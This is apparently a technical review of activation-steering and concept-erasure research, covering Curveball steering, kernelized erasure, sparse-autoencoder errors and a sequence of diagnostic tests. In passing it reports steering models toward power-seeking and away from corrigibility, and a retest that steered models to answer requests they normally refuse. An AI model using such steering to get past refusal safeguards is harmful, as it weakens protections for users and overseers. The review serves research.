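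Oozeer and colleagues, who include three of the Curveball authors, are more cautious about curvature than the Curveball paper. They claim that one can learn a useful approximation of a smooth surface of activations, but not that a true one exists. They also write that kernelized steering learns no explicit geometry for the paths between activations. Their own method trains an encoder so that distances between codes match distances between the model's output distributions. Its paths gave more natural outputs than linear steering and a fitted curve for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. So even an encoder trained on outputs followed the model's behavior well on only some tasks. Kernel PCA doesn't use outputs, so it has no direct way to distinguish curvature that affects behavior from curvature that doesn't.

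### Tests on synthetic spheres

Raval and colleagues also compared Curveball with linear steering on synthetic spheres, where they could set the curvature. Curveball did better in 72.9% of the conditions. The methods performed about equally when the curvature was below 2. When it was above about 8, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball stayed stable. The gap widened as the steering strength increased.

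These tests used the weighted average as the inverse map, and that choice alone could explain the stability. A weighted average can't leave the convex hull of the training points, so apart from the residual, its output stays inside the sphere at any strength. The language-model experiments used polynomial ridge regression, which has no such limit, so the stability on spheres may not carry over to them.

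The size of the sphere may also matter. The curvature of a sphere is usually defined as one over its radius, so a sphere of curvature 2 has a radius of 0.5, and one of curvature 8 has a radius of 0.125. A straight step of length 1 along the tangent ends 2.2 radii from the center of the first sphere and 8.1 radii from the center of the second. If the steering strengths were the same for all spheres, linear steering did worse partly because its steps were too long for the smaller ones.

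### Results on Llama and Phi

Raval and colleagues tested steering for eight concepts on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviors, they used multiple-choice questions and measured how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the answer that showed the behavior. "Self-awareness" meant, for instance, answering as an AI instead of claiming to have eaten breakfast. For the four tone traits, another language model scored open-ended responses from 0 to 100, and the result is the average gain over unsteered responses. Each entry is the largest effect across steering strengths.

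| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

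Curveball outperformed linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, did worse in five and tied in one. It did best on the multiple-choice questions, where it came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. On the tone traits, it did better than linear steering on average for Phi but much worse for Llama, where it gained only 26 points on rudeness, compared with 86 for linear steering. The paper's conclusion that Curveball consistently improves on linear steering is therefore too strong.

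The multiple-choice gains are hard to interpret without a measure of fluency. Raval and colleagues shuffled the order of the two options, so a model too damaged to understand the question would choose the behavior about half the time. If the unsteered model had almost never chosen it, damage alone could add nearly 50 points. The 47-point gain for power-seeking on Llama could therefore reflect either steering or damage. The 93.4-point gain for corrigibility on Phi is Curveball's strongest single result, because it is too large to come from guessing.

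The linear baseline, which worked with PCA coordinates, may also have been weak. If it kept only 20 components, like Curveball, it lost any part of the mean difference outside those 20 directions, which the usual difference of means keeps. This could help explain why linear steering moved Phi by less than 3 points on every multiple-choice behavior, although it had large effects on Phi's tone.

Some of the trait results for Phi look odd. Curveball's average gain was exactly 100 for both rudeness and sadness, which requires every unsteered response to score 0 and every steered one to score 100. All but one of Phi's other trait results are multiples of five. The averages may therefore come from few responses or from coarse scores, so small differences between them shouldn't count for much.

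### The October 2026 retest

Abdullaev and colleagues compared steering methods, including Curveball, on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The goal was to change how the models responded to requests they normally refuse. For each method, they chose the layer and strength with the largest effect on a validation set, but only among settings that kept the model fluent. They measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and allowed it to rise by at most 5% on ordinary prompts.

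Under these rules, Curveball had almost no effect on any of the three models, while a linear method had a large effect on all of them. On two of the models, Curveball had a strong effect at some settings, but perplexity exceeded the limit at those settings. On the third, no setting tested had much effect.

If the same pattern held in the original tests, which reported the largest effect at any strength, some of Curveball's gains came with a loss of fluency that the results don't show. The retest used different models and behaviors, so it can't establish whether this happened.

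The retest also gave Curveball only 256 reference activations, while the original experiments used 1,500 to 2,000. Abdullaev and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put Curveball at a disadvantage, but write that they kept the comparison to highlight how hard nonlinear steering is with little data.

A rough count suggests the disadvantage was large. They used a degree-3 polynomial kernel and 20 components. If the inverse map applies the same kernel to the coordinates, as scikit-learn does, then each number in the returned activation is a cubic polynomial in 20 variables, which has 1,771 coefficients. The 256 examples can't determine them all, so the ridge penalty determines the rest. A quadratic map has only 231 coefficients, so degree 2 would have been a fairer choice for this amount of data.

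The same count raises a concern about the original experiments whenever they used degree 3. With 1,500 to 2,000 examples, there were about as many examples as coefficients, and a fit with little regularization is then very sensitive to noise. Here, noise is everything in an activation that the 20 coordinates don't determine. Some of the map's curvature would come from the particular activations in the training sample and would change with a different sample.

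The strengths tested may also have mattered. Suppose a steering method works when it moves the activation by a distance between 5 and 20. With linear steering, the largest strength that works is four times the smallest. Where the cubic term dominates, distance grows with the cube of the strength, so the largest is only about 1.6 times the smallest. A search over widely spaced strengths could go straight from no effect to lost fluency. Abdullaev and colleagues also edit only the last token of the prompt by default, while Curveball edits every new token. That could weaken a method designed for repeated edits, although the linear method worked well under the same default.

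Neither group says much about how the accuracy of the inverse map affects the model's behavior. Raval and colleagues plot reconstruction error for unedited activations and say that degrees 2 and 3 usually gave similar errors. They link this error to behavior only once, reporting that using 10 components made both reconstruction and steering worse. That comparison doesn't isolate the inverse map, because dropping components also changes the steering direction. They don't report the error for edited points or compare error with steering across concepts. Abdullaev and colleagues don't report reconstruction error. It is therefore unclear whether Curveball failed in the retest because of a poor inverse map, an unsuitable kernel, too little data or a lack of useful curvature.

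Replacing D with an affine map fitted to the same activations, while keeping the kernel, the coordinates and the steering direction s, would isolate the effect of the inverse map's curvature. The method would then add the same vector to every token's activation. If it steers as well as before with the same loss of fluency, the curvature contributes nothing, and any advantage over ordinary linear steering comes from the direction that kernel PCA helped to choose.

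## Erasing a concept through a kernel space

Kernelized concept erasure, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes a property such as gender from word vectors by projecting out one direction in a kernel feature space. A linear classifier then predicts gender from the edited features no better than chance. But after a network maps those features back to word vectors, a small neural classifier recovers gender with 97% accuracy. This is the best-documented case of an edit that succeeds in the feature space and weakens when mapped back, because Ravfogel and colleagues tested for gender in both the edited features and the resulting word vectors.

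### The game and the inverse network

The main experiments use GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, scaled here to length 1. Ravfogel and colleagues projected these vectors onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then labeled the 7,500 words at the "he" end male and the 7,500 at the "she" end female. A linear classifier separates the unedited vectors with over 99% accuracy, as expected, since the labels come from a linear direction.

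The method has three steps.

1. Choose a kernel and compute 1,024 Nyström features φ̃(x) for each word. The exact version of the next step takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of training words, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per evaluation for the 7,350 words they trained on.
2. Find a projection P that removes one direction from the features and makes gender as hard as possible to predict. This is an adversarial game,

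   min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPφ̃(xₙ)),

   where yₙ is the label, θ a linear classifier and ℓ its loss. Training alternates between improving θ against the current P and improving P against the current θ.
3. Train a network f that takes the original vector x and returns an erased one, by minimizing

   ‖Pφ̃(x) − φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)φ̃(f(x))‖².

The first term of this loss is the squared feature-space error. The second penalizes whatever the returned vector still has along the removed direction. Since P is an orthogonal projection, the first term already contains that penalty once, so the sum equals

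‖P(φ̃(x) − φ̃(f(x)))‖² + 2‖(I − P)φ̃(f(x))‖².

An error along the concept direction therefore costs only twice as much as an equal error along any other direction.

The network adds its output to x, so it only has to learn the change. Its input is the original vector, which still includes gender, whereas the inverse maps described earlier take the edited coordinates as input. Only the loss penalizes any gender information left in the output.

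### Gender accuracy after the return

A linear classifier scored 50.59% on the edited features, almost the same as the 50.58% from always guessing the larger class. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the word vectors mapped back from the kernel space, using the same kernel and settings as for the erasure. Average accuracy was 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for the Laplace kernel, which resembles the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates.

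The accuracies behind these averages vary widely. The table gives the accuracy in percent for different values of γ, which multiplies x·y in the polynomial kernels (γx·y + 1)ᵖ and the distance in the other two kernels. For the Gaussian, γ equals 1/(2σ²).

| Kernel | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 49 | 49 | 54 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 49 | 65 | 92 | – |
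| Gaussian | – | 49 | 68 | 89 |
| Laplace | – | 62 | 77 | 88 |

Erasure looks perfect at small γ and nearly useless at large γ. For unit vectors, a polynomial or Gaussian kernel with a small γ is almost linear. In the degree-3 kernel with γ = 0.05, for example, the coefficient is 0.15 for the linear term and 0.0075 for the quadratic term.

Most other classifiers recovered gender regardless of the kernel used for the erasure. A network with one hidden layer scored 97% every time. A polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, a Gaussian one 93% to 96%, and a Laplace one 89% to 94%. The exceptions were linear classifiers (54% to 65%), sigmoid ones (49%) and ones that used an equal mix of all the kernels (49% to 64%).

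The sigmoid classifier's result is weak evidence about the erasure. Its kernel, tanh(0.01 x·y), is practically the linear kernel divided by 100 for vectors of length 1. In a support vector machine, the type of classifier used here, dividing the kernel by 100 has the same effect as penalizing large weights 100 times more strongly. The score of 49%, with no variation between runs, is what one would expect from a classifier that gives every word the same label.

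The same suspicion applies to the 49% entries in the table. All degree-3 polynomial kernels with a positive constant have the same features, the products of up to three coordinates, and differ only in how they weight them. After erasure with the degree-3 kernel at γ = 0.05, a classifier with that kernel scored 49%, but one with the kernel (0.5 x·y + 0.3)³ scored 98%. The second kernel gives 30 times more weight to quadratic terms and 1,000 times more to cubic ones. Both classifiers therefore had the features that carried the information, but the first weighted them too lightly to use it. The rise in accuracy from left to right in the table is probably due more to stronger classifiers than to worse mappings back to activations.

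### A small error and a failed erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how closely the returned vectors matched their targets. The relative reconstruction error averaged 1.81% across kernels and runs, and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%. Their printed formula uses a squared norm, so the figure is presumably the squared feature-space error divided by the squared length of the target. Measured by length instead, the average error would be about 13% and the largest about 28%. With 1,024 directions, each holds on average only 0.1% of the squared length, so a concept that occupies one direction can remain in the returned vectors even when the error is this small.

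The percentage also looks small because one feature is the same for every word. For the kernel (0.05 x·y + 1)², the squared length of φ(x) is about 1.10, of which this constant feature contributes 1. All differences between words are in the remaining 9%, so a network that returned the zero vector for every word would have an error of only about 9%. If this kernel had the average error of 1.81%, the mapping back to activations would have lost about a fifth of what distinguishes one word from another, measured in squared length.

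A better comparison is with an f that returns x unchanged, whose only error would be the component that P removes. If gender made up a tenth of the variable part for this kernel, leaving gender fully intact would give an error of about 0.9%, half the reported average. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report the error of the unchanged vectors, so we can't tell from the 1.81% whether mapping back to activations preserved the edit. The fall in a linear classifier's accuracy from over 99% to between 54% and 65% is better evidence that the network removed something.

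### Separating the causes

#### The edit and the nearest pre-image

Erasure can fail even with the best possible inverse. Take the six-feature kernel (x·y + 1)² and the four activations (±1, ±1), and let the concept be the sign of the first coordinate, x₁. The two classes have the same average for every feature except √2·x₁, so the erasure sets that feature to zero. The class means are then equal, and no linear classifier on the edited features can beat a constant guess. But the features √2·x₁x₂ and √2·x₂ remain, and dividing the first by the second gives x₁, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept.

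No activation has these edited features. The activation whose features are closest to them is about (0.67, 1.06) for the original (1, 1) and (−0.67, 1.06) for (−1, 1). Mapping back to activations restores two thirds of the erased feature, because matching x₁² and x₁x₂ requires a nonzero x₁. Even a linear classifier can then predict the concept from the first coordinate. The extra penalty in Ravfogel and colleagues' loss reduces the magnitude of that coordinate only from 0.67 to about 0.45. The activation (0, 1) does not contain the concept, but its features are 1.73 from the edited features, compared with 1.18 for the closest activation. In this example, reducing the feature-space error conflicts with erasing the concept.

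*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the general point that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the edited features with a linear classifier. Training a neural network on those features would show how much of the 97% was already present before they were mapped back to activations.

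#### The inverse network

The linear kernel isolates the network's error. With this kernel, the edited point is itself a word vector, and 1,024 landmarks are more than enough to represent 300 dimensions exactly, so an exact pre-image exists. A linear classifier still scored 54% on the network's output (with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs) instead of about 51%, so the network was slightly inaccurate even in the easiest case. Its error may be larger for nonlinear kernels, where no similar test separates it from the other causes.

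#### The Nyström approximation

Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from the approximate Nyström features but tested the returned vectors with exact kernels. For 300-dimensional vectors, the exact degree-2 kernel has 45,451 features and the degree-3 kernel has about 4.6 million. The projection acts on at most 1,024 combinations of these features, so the exact classifiers could use differences between the classes that the erasure did not remove. Repeating the same-kernel test with the Nyström features would measure this effect.

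#### Features of other kernels

A different kernel or a neural network can also use features that the erasing kernel lacks, which is how Ravfogel and colleagues explain why protection doesn't transfer. They add that a degree-2 polynomial kernel lacks even the linear kernel's features, but that is true only without a constant term, and all their polynomial kernels had one. The missing-feature explanation fits a Laplace or neural classifier better than a cubic classifier after cubic erasure.

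For a polynomial kernel, this problem would remain even with a perfect inverse. Suppose every edited point had an exact pre-image and the class means were equal. With a degree-2 kernel, the two classes of returned activations would have the same means and covariances, but they could still differ in the averages of products of three coordinates.

With a Gaussian kernel, exact pre-images would erase the concept completely. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that two distributions with the same mean image under this kernel are identical, so no classifier could tell the returned classes apart. But if a nonlinear classifier can still find the concept in the edited features, some of those features have no exact pre-image, and using the nearest pre-images instead doesn't guarantee that the classes will be indistinguishable.

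After erasure with the linear kernel, the neural network scored 97%, and the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace classifiers scored 98%, 96% and 93%. These scores are nearly identical to those after erasure with curved kernels. Whatever the cause, curved kernels added no measurable protection over linear erasure against these classifiers.

### What the returned vectors preserved

Mapping the edited word vectors back to the original space did little damage to the other information in them. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how well similarities between word vectors correlated with human ratings of the same pairs. The correlation was 0.400 before the erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it, depending on the kernel. Most nearest neighbors stayed the same, although "wise" replaced "how" among the neighbors of "smart".

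They also applied the method with a Gaussian kernel to vectors from BERT, an early language model, that represent short biographies. A linear classifier predicted the person's profession with 76.93% accuracy before the erasure and 74.19% after. They don't report how accurately gender can be predicted from these vectors once they are mapped back from the kernel space, so it is unclear how much gender information the erasure removed for the loss of 2.7 points.

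Erasure looked more successful on a word-association test, which measures whether male names are closer than female names to scientific terms, relative to artistic ones. The effect size fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for all kernels, and the linear kernel, at 0.74, weakened the association about as much as the others. With any of these kernels, a classifier can still recover gender almost perfectly despite this reduction, because the test compares average similarities while the classifier can use any pattern.

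### Methods that train the erasing map directly

Later methods mostly avoid mapping edits back from kernel space by training a map on the representations directly. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a network called KRaM whose loss pushes apart representations that share a concept label. A second term keeps the total volume of the representations roughly constant, since otherwise the classes could spread out without mixing. The kernel compares concept labels instead of activations, so no edited point needs a pre-image.

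On GloVe, a neural classifier predicted gender from KRaM's output with 52.6% accuracy. But KRaM also damaged the embeddings substantially. The correlation with human ratings on another word-similarity test fell from 0.70 to 0.48, and the share of nearest neighbors that stayed the same was 0.65, on a scale where random vectors score 0.50 and unchanged ones score 1.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also report 63.5% for kernelized concept erasure, far below the 97% in the original paper. They give a rank of 100 for its output, although the returned word vectors have 300 numbers. They may have tested edited features built from fewer landmarks, in which case the 63.5% doesn't involve an inverse. The output's neighbor score of 0.62 suggests that the erasure also removed much of the other information.

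Saillenfest and Lemberger object that erasure has to discard information, whereas networks like KRaM's are invertible functions that become nearly non-invertible only through training. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection of the original vectors. It uses a Gaussian kernel only in the loss, to measure how far apart the two classes remain after projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping more preserves more of the other information but erases the concept less thoroughly.

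Akbari and colleagues found that earlier nonlinear methods left more of the concept recoverable than the methods' own tests had suggested. They trained several nonlinear classifiers to predict the concept from each erased representation and recorded the best score. On BERT vectors, the best of the earlier methods they tested, which included KRaM, still left that score 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the data set and on whether they had fine-tuned BERT. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to minimize the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. Obliviator reduced the best classifier's score to close to chance.

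One can train a new classifier on the outputs of KRaM or Obliviator, but the later layers of a language model can't use those outputs as activations, which steering would require. KRaM rescales its outputs to a fixed length and doesn't train them to resemble the original vectors, and Obliviator's outputs are new coordinates computed from kernel features.

Linear erasure also remains in use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main method but also tests nonlinear attacks. It notes that equalizing means on the fitting data may leave them unequal on new data.

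### How much perfect erasure must cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information that an erased representation Z can keep about the original X if it contains nothing about the concept A:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information that Z and X share, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know the concept. If the 15,000 gendered GloVe words are equally likely, identifying one takes 13.9 bits, and its gender accounts for 1 of them. Perfect erasure could in principle keep the other 12.9.

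The bound is easy to reach in this case by pairing each male word with a female word and giving both the same output, which identifies the pair but not the gender. In the four-point example, sending both (1, 1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1) does the same. More generally, the paper constructs maps that reach the bound when the classes have the same set of probabilities, in any order. Otherwise, its method pairs the distributions at random in the best proportions it can find, which still erases the concept perfectly but keeps less information.

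The bound measures information in bits, regardless of meaning, so any pairing of equally likely words reaches it, even one that gives "king" and an unrelated female word the same vector. It also doesn't address whether the edited vectors lie in the regions that later layers were trained on. The theory assumes a finite set of representations with known probabilities. For real embeddings, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* has to estimate these probabilities from samples, which it names as a limitation. On GloVe, its method leaked less information about gender than KRaM and kept a similar amount of other information.

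### A learned way back

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z = e(x), and the decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c),

averaged over the data in the first term. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't have to contain it, and the HSIC term penalizes z if it does. If the reconstruction were perfect and z fully independent of c, z would hold everything about x except the concept. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the concept to begin with, which is rarely true of gender and profession.

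On biographies encoded with BERT, they kept profession accuracy at about 74% while reducing gender accuracy to about 56%, which is near chance. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels in training. The erasure was less complete on Llama-3.2-1B, where gender accuracy was still about 63%.

The decoder is also a safer way to get back to activations than the network Ravfogel and colleagues use in kernelized concept erasure. If z is independent of the concept, so is anything computed from z alone. Decoding every z with the same label would therefore give activations that don't reveal the original concept, however inaccurate the decoder is. Their network doesn't guarantee this, because it takes the original vector as input.

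For text generation, however, Simai and colleagues found that replacing whole activations could let decoder errors build up from token to token. They instead use

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)],

where h is the original activation, c′ the desired label and β the strength. As in Curveball steering, the difference cancels errors that the two outputs share, but h′ also keeps whatever h contains that the decoder doesn't change, including traces of the concept. The independence of z then no longer guarantees erasure.

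When used for steering, the method cut the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Adding a fixed steering vector gave almost the same toxicity, 0.076, but a higher perplexity, 4.03. Simai and colleagues edited the final-layer activation, which the model converts directly into scores for the next token, so no later layer processed the edited activation.

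## Testing whether a returned activation can be relied on

An edit can fail even when the returned activation is close to its target, as in kernelized concept erasure. A small error also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a language model will process the activation normally, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

### Why average squared error is a poor guide

An inverse map can have a small squared error and still distort a steering edit. Suppose an activation x has length 20 in 2,048 dimensions, the steering shift has length 4, and the inverse map's error has length 2. The squared error is 4, only 1% of the activation's squared length, whichever way the error points. Its effect depends on how far it moves x along the directions that later layers use. Let the unit vector w be one such direction, and suppose the steering shift points along it. A randomly oriented error typically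 changes w·x by about 2/√2,048, or 0.044, which is about 1% of the shift. An error parallel to w changes w·x by 2, half the intended shift, and cancels half the edit if it points against the shift.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a large error on a single token. A mean squared error of 4 over 100 tokens can come from an error of length 2 on every token, or from 99 tokens with no error and one with an error of length 20, the same length as its activation.

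The effect of a small error on the output is approximately linear. Let y be the activation that a perfect inverse map would return, e the error, and f a number that the rest of the model computes from the activation, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. Then

f(y + e) − f(y) ≈ ∇f(y)·e = ‖∇f(y)‖ ‖e‖ cos θ,

where the gradient ∇f(y) measures the model's local sensitivity and θ is the angle between the gradient and the error. If the gradient has length 0.5, an aligned error of length 2 changes the score difference by 1, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by 2.7. A randomly oriented error changes the odds by about 2%.

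This relation is a weak guarantee because the gradient at y describes only the immediate surroundings of y. A true bound needs the largest gradient anywhere between y and y + e. Multiplying the largest possible sensitivities of all the later layers gives an upper limit, but it is usually far too large to be useful. The relation also covers only one output at one token, while attention carries the error to later tokens. In addition, y is unknown after an edit.

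The linear approximation works better as a diagnostic on unedited activations, where the correct answer is x itself and the error is known. One can compare the output change it predicts from that error with the actual change. If the two do not match, the errors are too large for the approximation to hold.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Most evidence on how reconstruction errors affect language models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximately reconstructs an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed next-token probabilities much more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions.

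Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this on a small early language model, but showed that the result depends largely on the kind of noise the SAE errors are compared with. Random directions spread the noise evenly over all dimensions, while real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. When they instead moved activations along the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, the effect was generally close to that of the SAE errors, although it varied by layer. SAE errors may therefore do more damage than evenly spread noise simply because they lie in directions the model uses. In the example above, if the whole error lay in 50 such dimensions, its typical overlap with a direction among them would be 2/√50, or 0.28, six times as much as before.

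SAE errors are also systematic, so they don't average out over many tokens as independent noise would. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) briefly trained finished SAEs on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change. This removed 20% to 50% of the increase in the model's prediction loss. A rank-two correction, which can change the output in only two directions, achieved more than half of that reduction. Results on other tests of the SAEs were mixed.

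Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence of what will happen when someone edits the code. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B. The share of variance that an SAE failed to reconstruct was only weakly correlated (between −0.11 and 0.03) with errors in predicting the combined effects of its features on behavior. A theorem in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the extreme case where all activations lie along one line. Infinitely many SAEs then reconstruct the activations perfectly, and two of these can have almost perpendicular dictionary directions, so raising one feature would move the activation in very different directions depending on the SAE.

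Conversely, a map that reconstructs activations poorly can still steer a model. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used one network to describe activations of Qwen3-1.7B in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The reconstructions preserved 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning traces. Vitenko edited 35 descriptions from one reasoning trace, took the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original texts, and averaged the 35 differences. Adding the resulting vector between paragraphs shortened the model's answers to school math problems by 46%, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. As in Curveball steering, the subtraction cancels errors that the two rebuilt activations share, and the averaging reduces the rest. A kernel method that computes a separate shift for each token benefits only from the subtraction.

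None of these experiments used a kernel inverse. Most of the maps described earlier return weighted sums of training activations, so their errors probably also lie mainly in the directions in which activations vary. Noise with matching covariance is therefore a fairer comparison for them than evenly spread noise, but none of the kernel studies discussed so far includes it. One could also train the inverse map partly on KL divergence, as Karvonen did with SAEs. That would improve reconstructions of unedited activations, but not necessarily of edited ones, for which the correct output is unknown.

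### A sequence of tests

The tests below start with those that are easiest to run and interpret. It makes sense to fix a failure before moving on, because the later tests can show that something is wrong without showing where.

1. Run the model with a steering strength of zero. If the method adds back the residual, the output should match the original model's up to rounding. Any larger difference points to a programming error, such as a wrong layer or a missing mean. Then switch off the residual to measure what the inverse map loses on its own. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives a convenient scale, on which 1 means that the prediction loss hasn't changed and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than the mean activation. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with the mean activation, the score is (7.0 − 3.2)/(7.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. KL divergence is worth measuring too,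 because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token.

2. Measure the round-trip error on activations from prompts that played no part in fitting the encoder or the inverse map. This detects overfitting. Look at the worst tokens as well as the average. Then fit a regression that predicts the residual from the kernel coordinates z. If the average residual changes along the steering direction, the inverse map has the wrong slope there, and adding back the residual won't correct it.

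3. Encode the returned activation y again and compare the result with the target. If the edit adds α times a unit vector s to z, a useful score is ‖E(y) − (z + αs)‖/α. It is 0 if the whole edit survived and 1 if the result is no closer to the target than the unedited activation was. This detects edits that the inverse map lost or distorted. It can't detect damage outside the retained coordinates, so the feature-space error is worth computing as well. For concept erasure, train new nonlinear classifiers on the returned activations.

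4. Repeat the procedure with other random seeds, random halves of the data and, for search methods, other starting points. Compare the shifts y − x that the different versions give the same token. If they differ as much as the shifts of different tokens within one version, the token-specific part of the steering is mostly noise. As a control, shuffle the class labels before computing the steering direction, which should remove the effect.

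5. Increase the steering strength in small steps, and record both the intended behavior and the KL divergence on unrelated text. Plot them against the length of the shift in the activation as well as against α, because a nonlinear inverse map can turn equal steps in α into very unequal shifts. This detects sudden jumps, and strengths beyond which the edit gets weaker.

6. Test prompts on other topics and in other formats and languages. This detects steering that works only near the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, also record each activation's largest kernel value with the training set. If it is close to zero, the kernel coordinates contain almost no information about that activation.

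7. Measure general ability with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and check behaviors that the edit should leave alone. This detects damage that a test of the target behavior misses.

8. Let the model write long answers, and track quality by token position. To find the cause of a decline, also run the steered model on a fixed text. If the decline appears only when the model writes its own text, the likely cause is that its mistakes become part of the input for later tokens.

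Studies of steering give some idea of what to expect from the last five tests. When *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) repeated its extraction with another seed, it recovered broadly similar but not identical concepts. That difference alone need not be a problem, because *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behavior for five traits in two models. Low similarity between two steering vectors is therefore less worrying than a difference in their effects on behavior. A vector that has the intended effect may still not be the model's own representation of the concept.

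Some concepts are harder to steer than others, whichever inverse map is used. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested difference-of-means steering on six models and 38 multiple-choice data sets. The ratio of the squared distance between the two class means to the total variance within the classes had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to increases in steering strength. One could compute the same ratio from kernel coordinates before fitting an inverse map, but nobody has shown that it predicts success there.

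*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Stronger intended effects generally came with worse side effects. No activation-steering method achieved a stronger effect than the best prompting baseline without causing more side effects. Comparing two methods only at the strengths where each has its largest effect is therefore misleading. A kernel method should beat linear steering at the same level of side effects, and it should also be compared with prompting. On prompts in four other languages, the intended effect often persisted, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

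Harder prompts can also reveal damage. Vitenko's vector barely changed accuracy on school problems but lowered it by 3 to 7 points on competition problems. With the vector at full strength, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems.

The results on general ability suggest testing widely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Steering one behavior could strengthen another even when steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so comparing directions cannot replace testing the outputs. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines on knowledge and fluency tests did not predict when the text would become incoherent, so a person or a judge model has to read the answers.

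*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes reducing the steering strength over time in long answers, because constant steering causes problems in multi-step reasoning. Differences in answer length can also distort comparisons. In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), unsteered answers averaged several hundred tokens and steered ones were far shorter, so the fair comparison covered only the first 50 tokens of each.

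### Steered activations match no prompt

An activation can pass all these tests and still be one that the model would never produce by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that linear steering almost always produces such activations. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in the activation space, because there are only countably many prompts and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space.

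The theorem for difference-of-means steering concerns the squared distance between the steered activation of one fixed prompt and the natural activation of another. If the model's components are real-analytic (a smoothness condition that common choices such as GELU meet), this distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so constructing one choice of weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first case. An exact match then has probability zero if the initial weights are random, and Mishra and colleagues argue that this remains true after finitely many training steps. They also prove that if someone chooses a steering vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

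The proof assumes that the prompts used to compute the steering vector vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a class. Mishra and colleagues write that this holds for all practical data sets. But chat templates usually start every prompt with the same tokens, which violates the second condition as stated. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof uses these assumptions only to construct that one set of weights.

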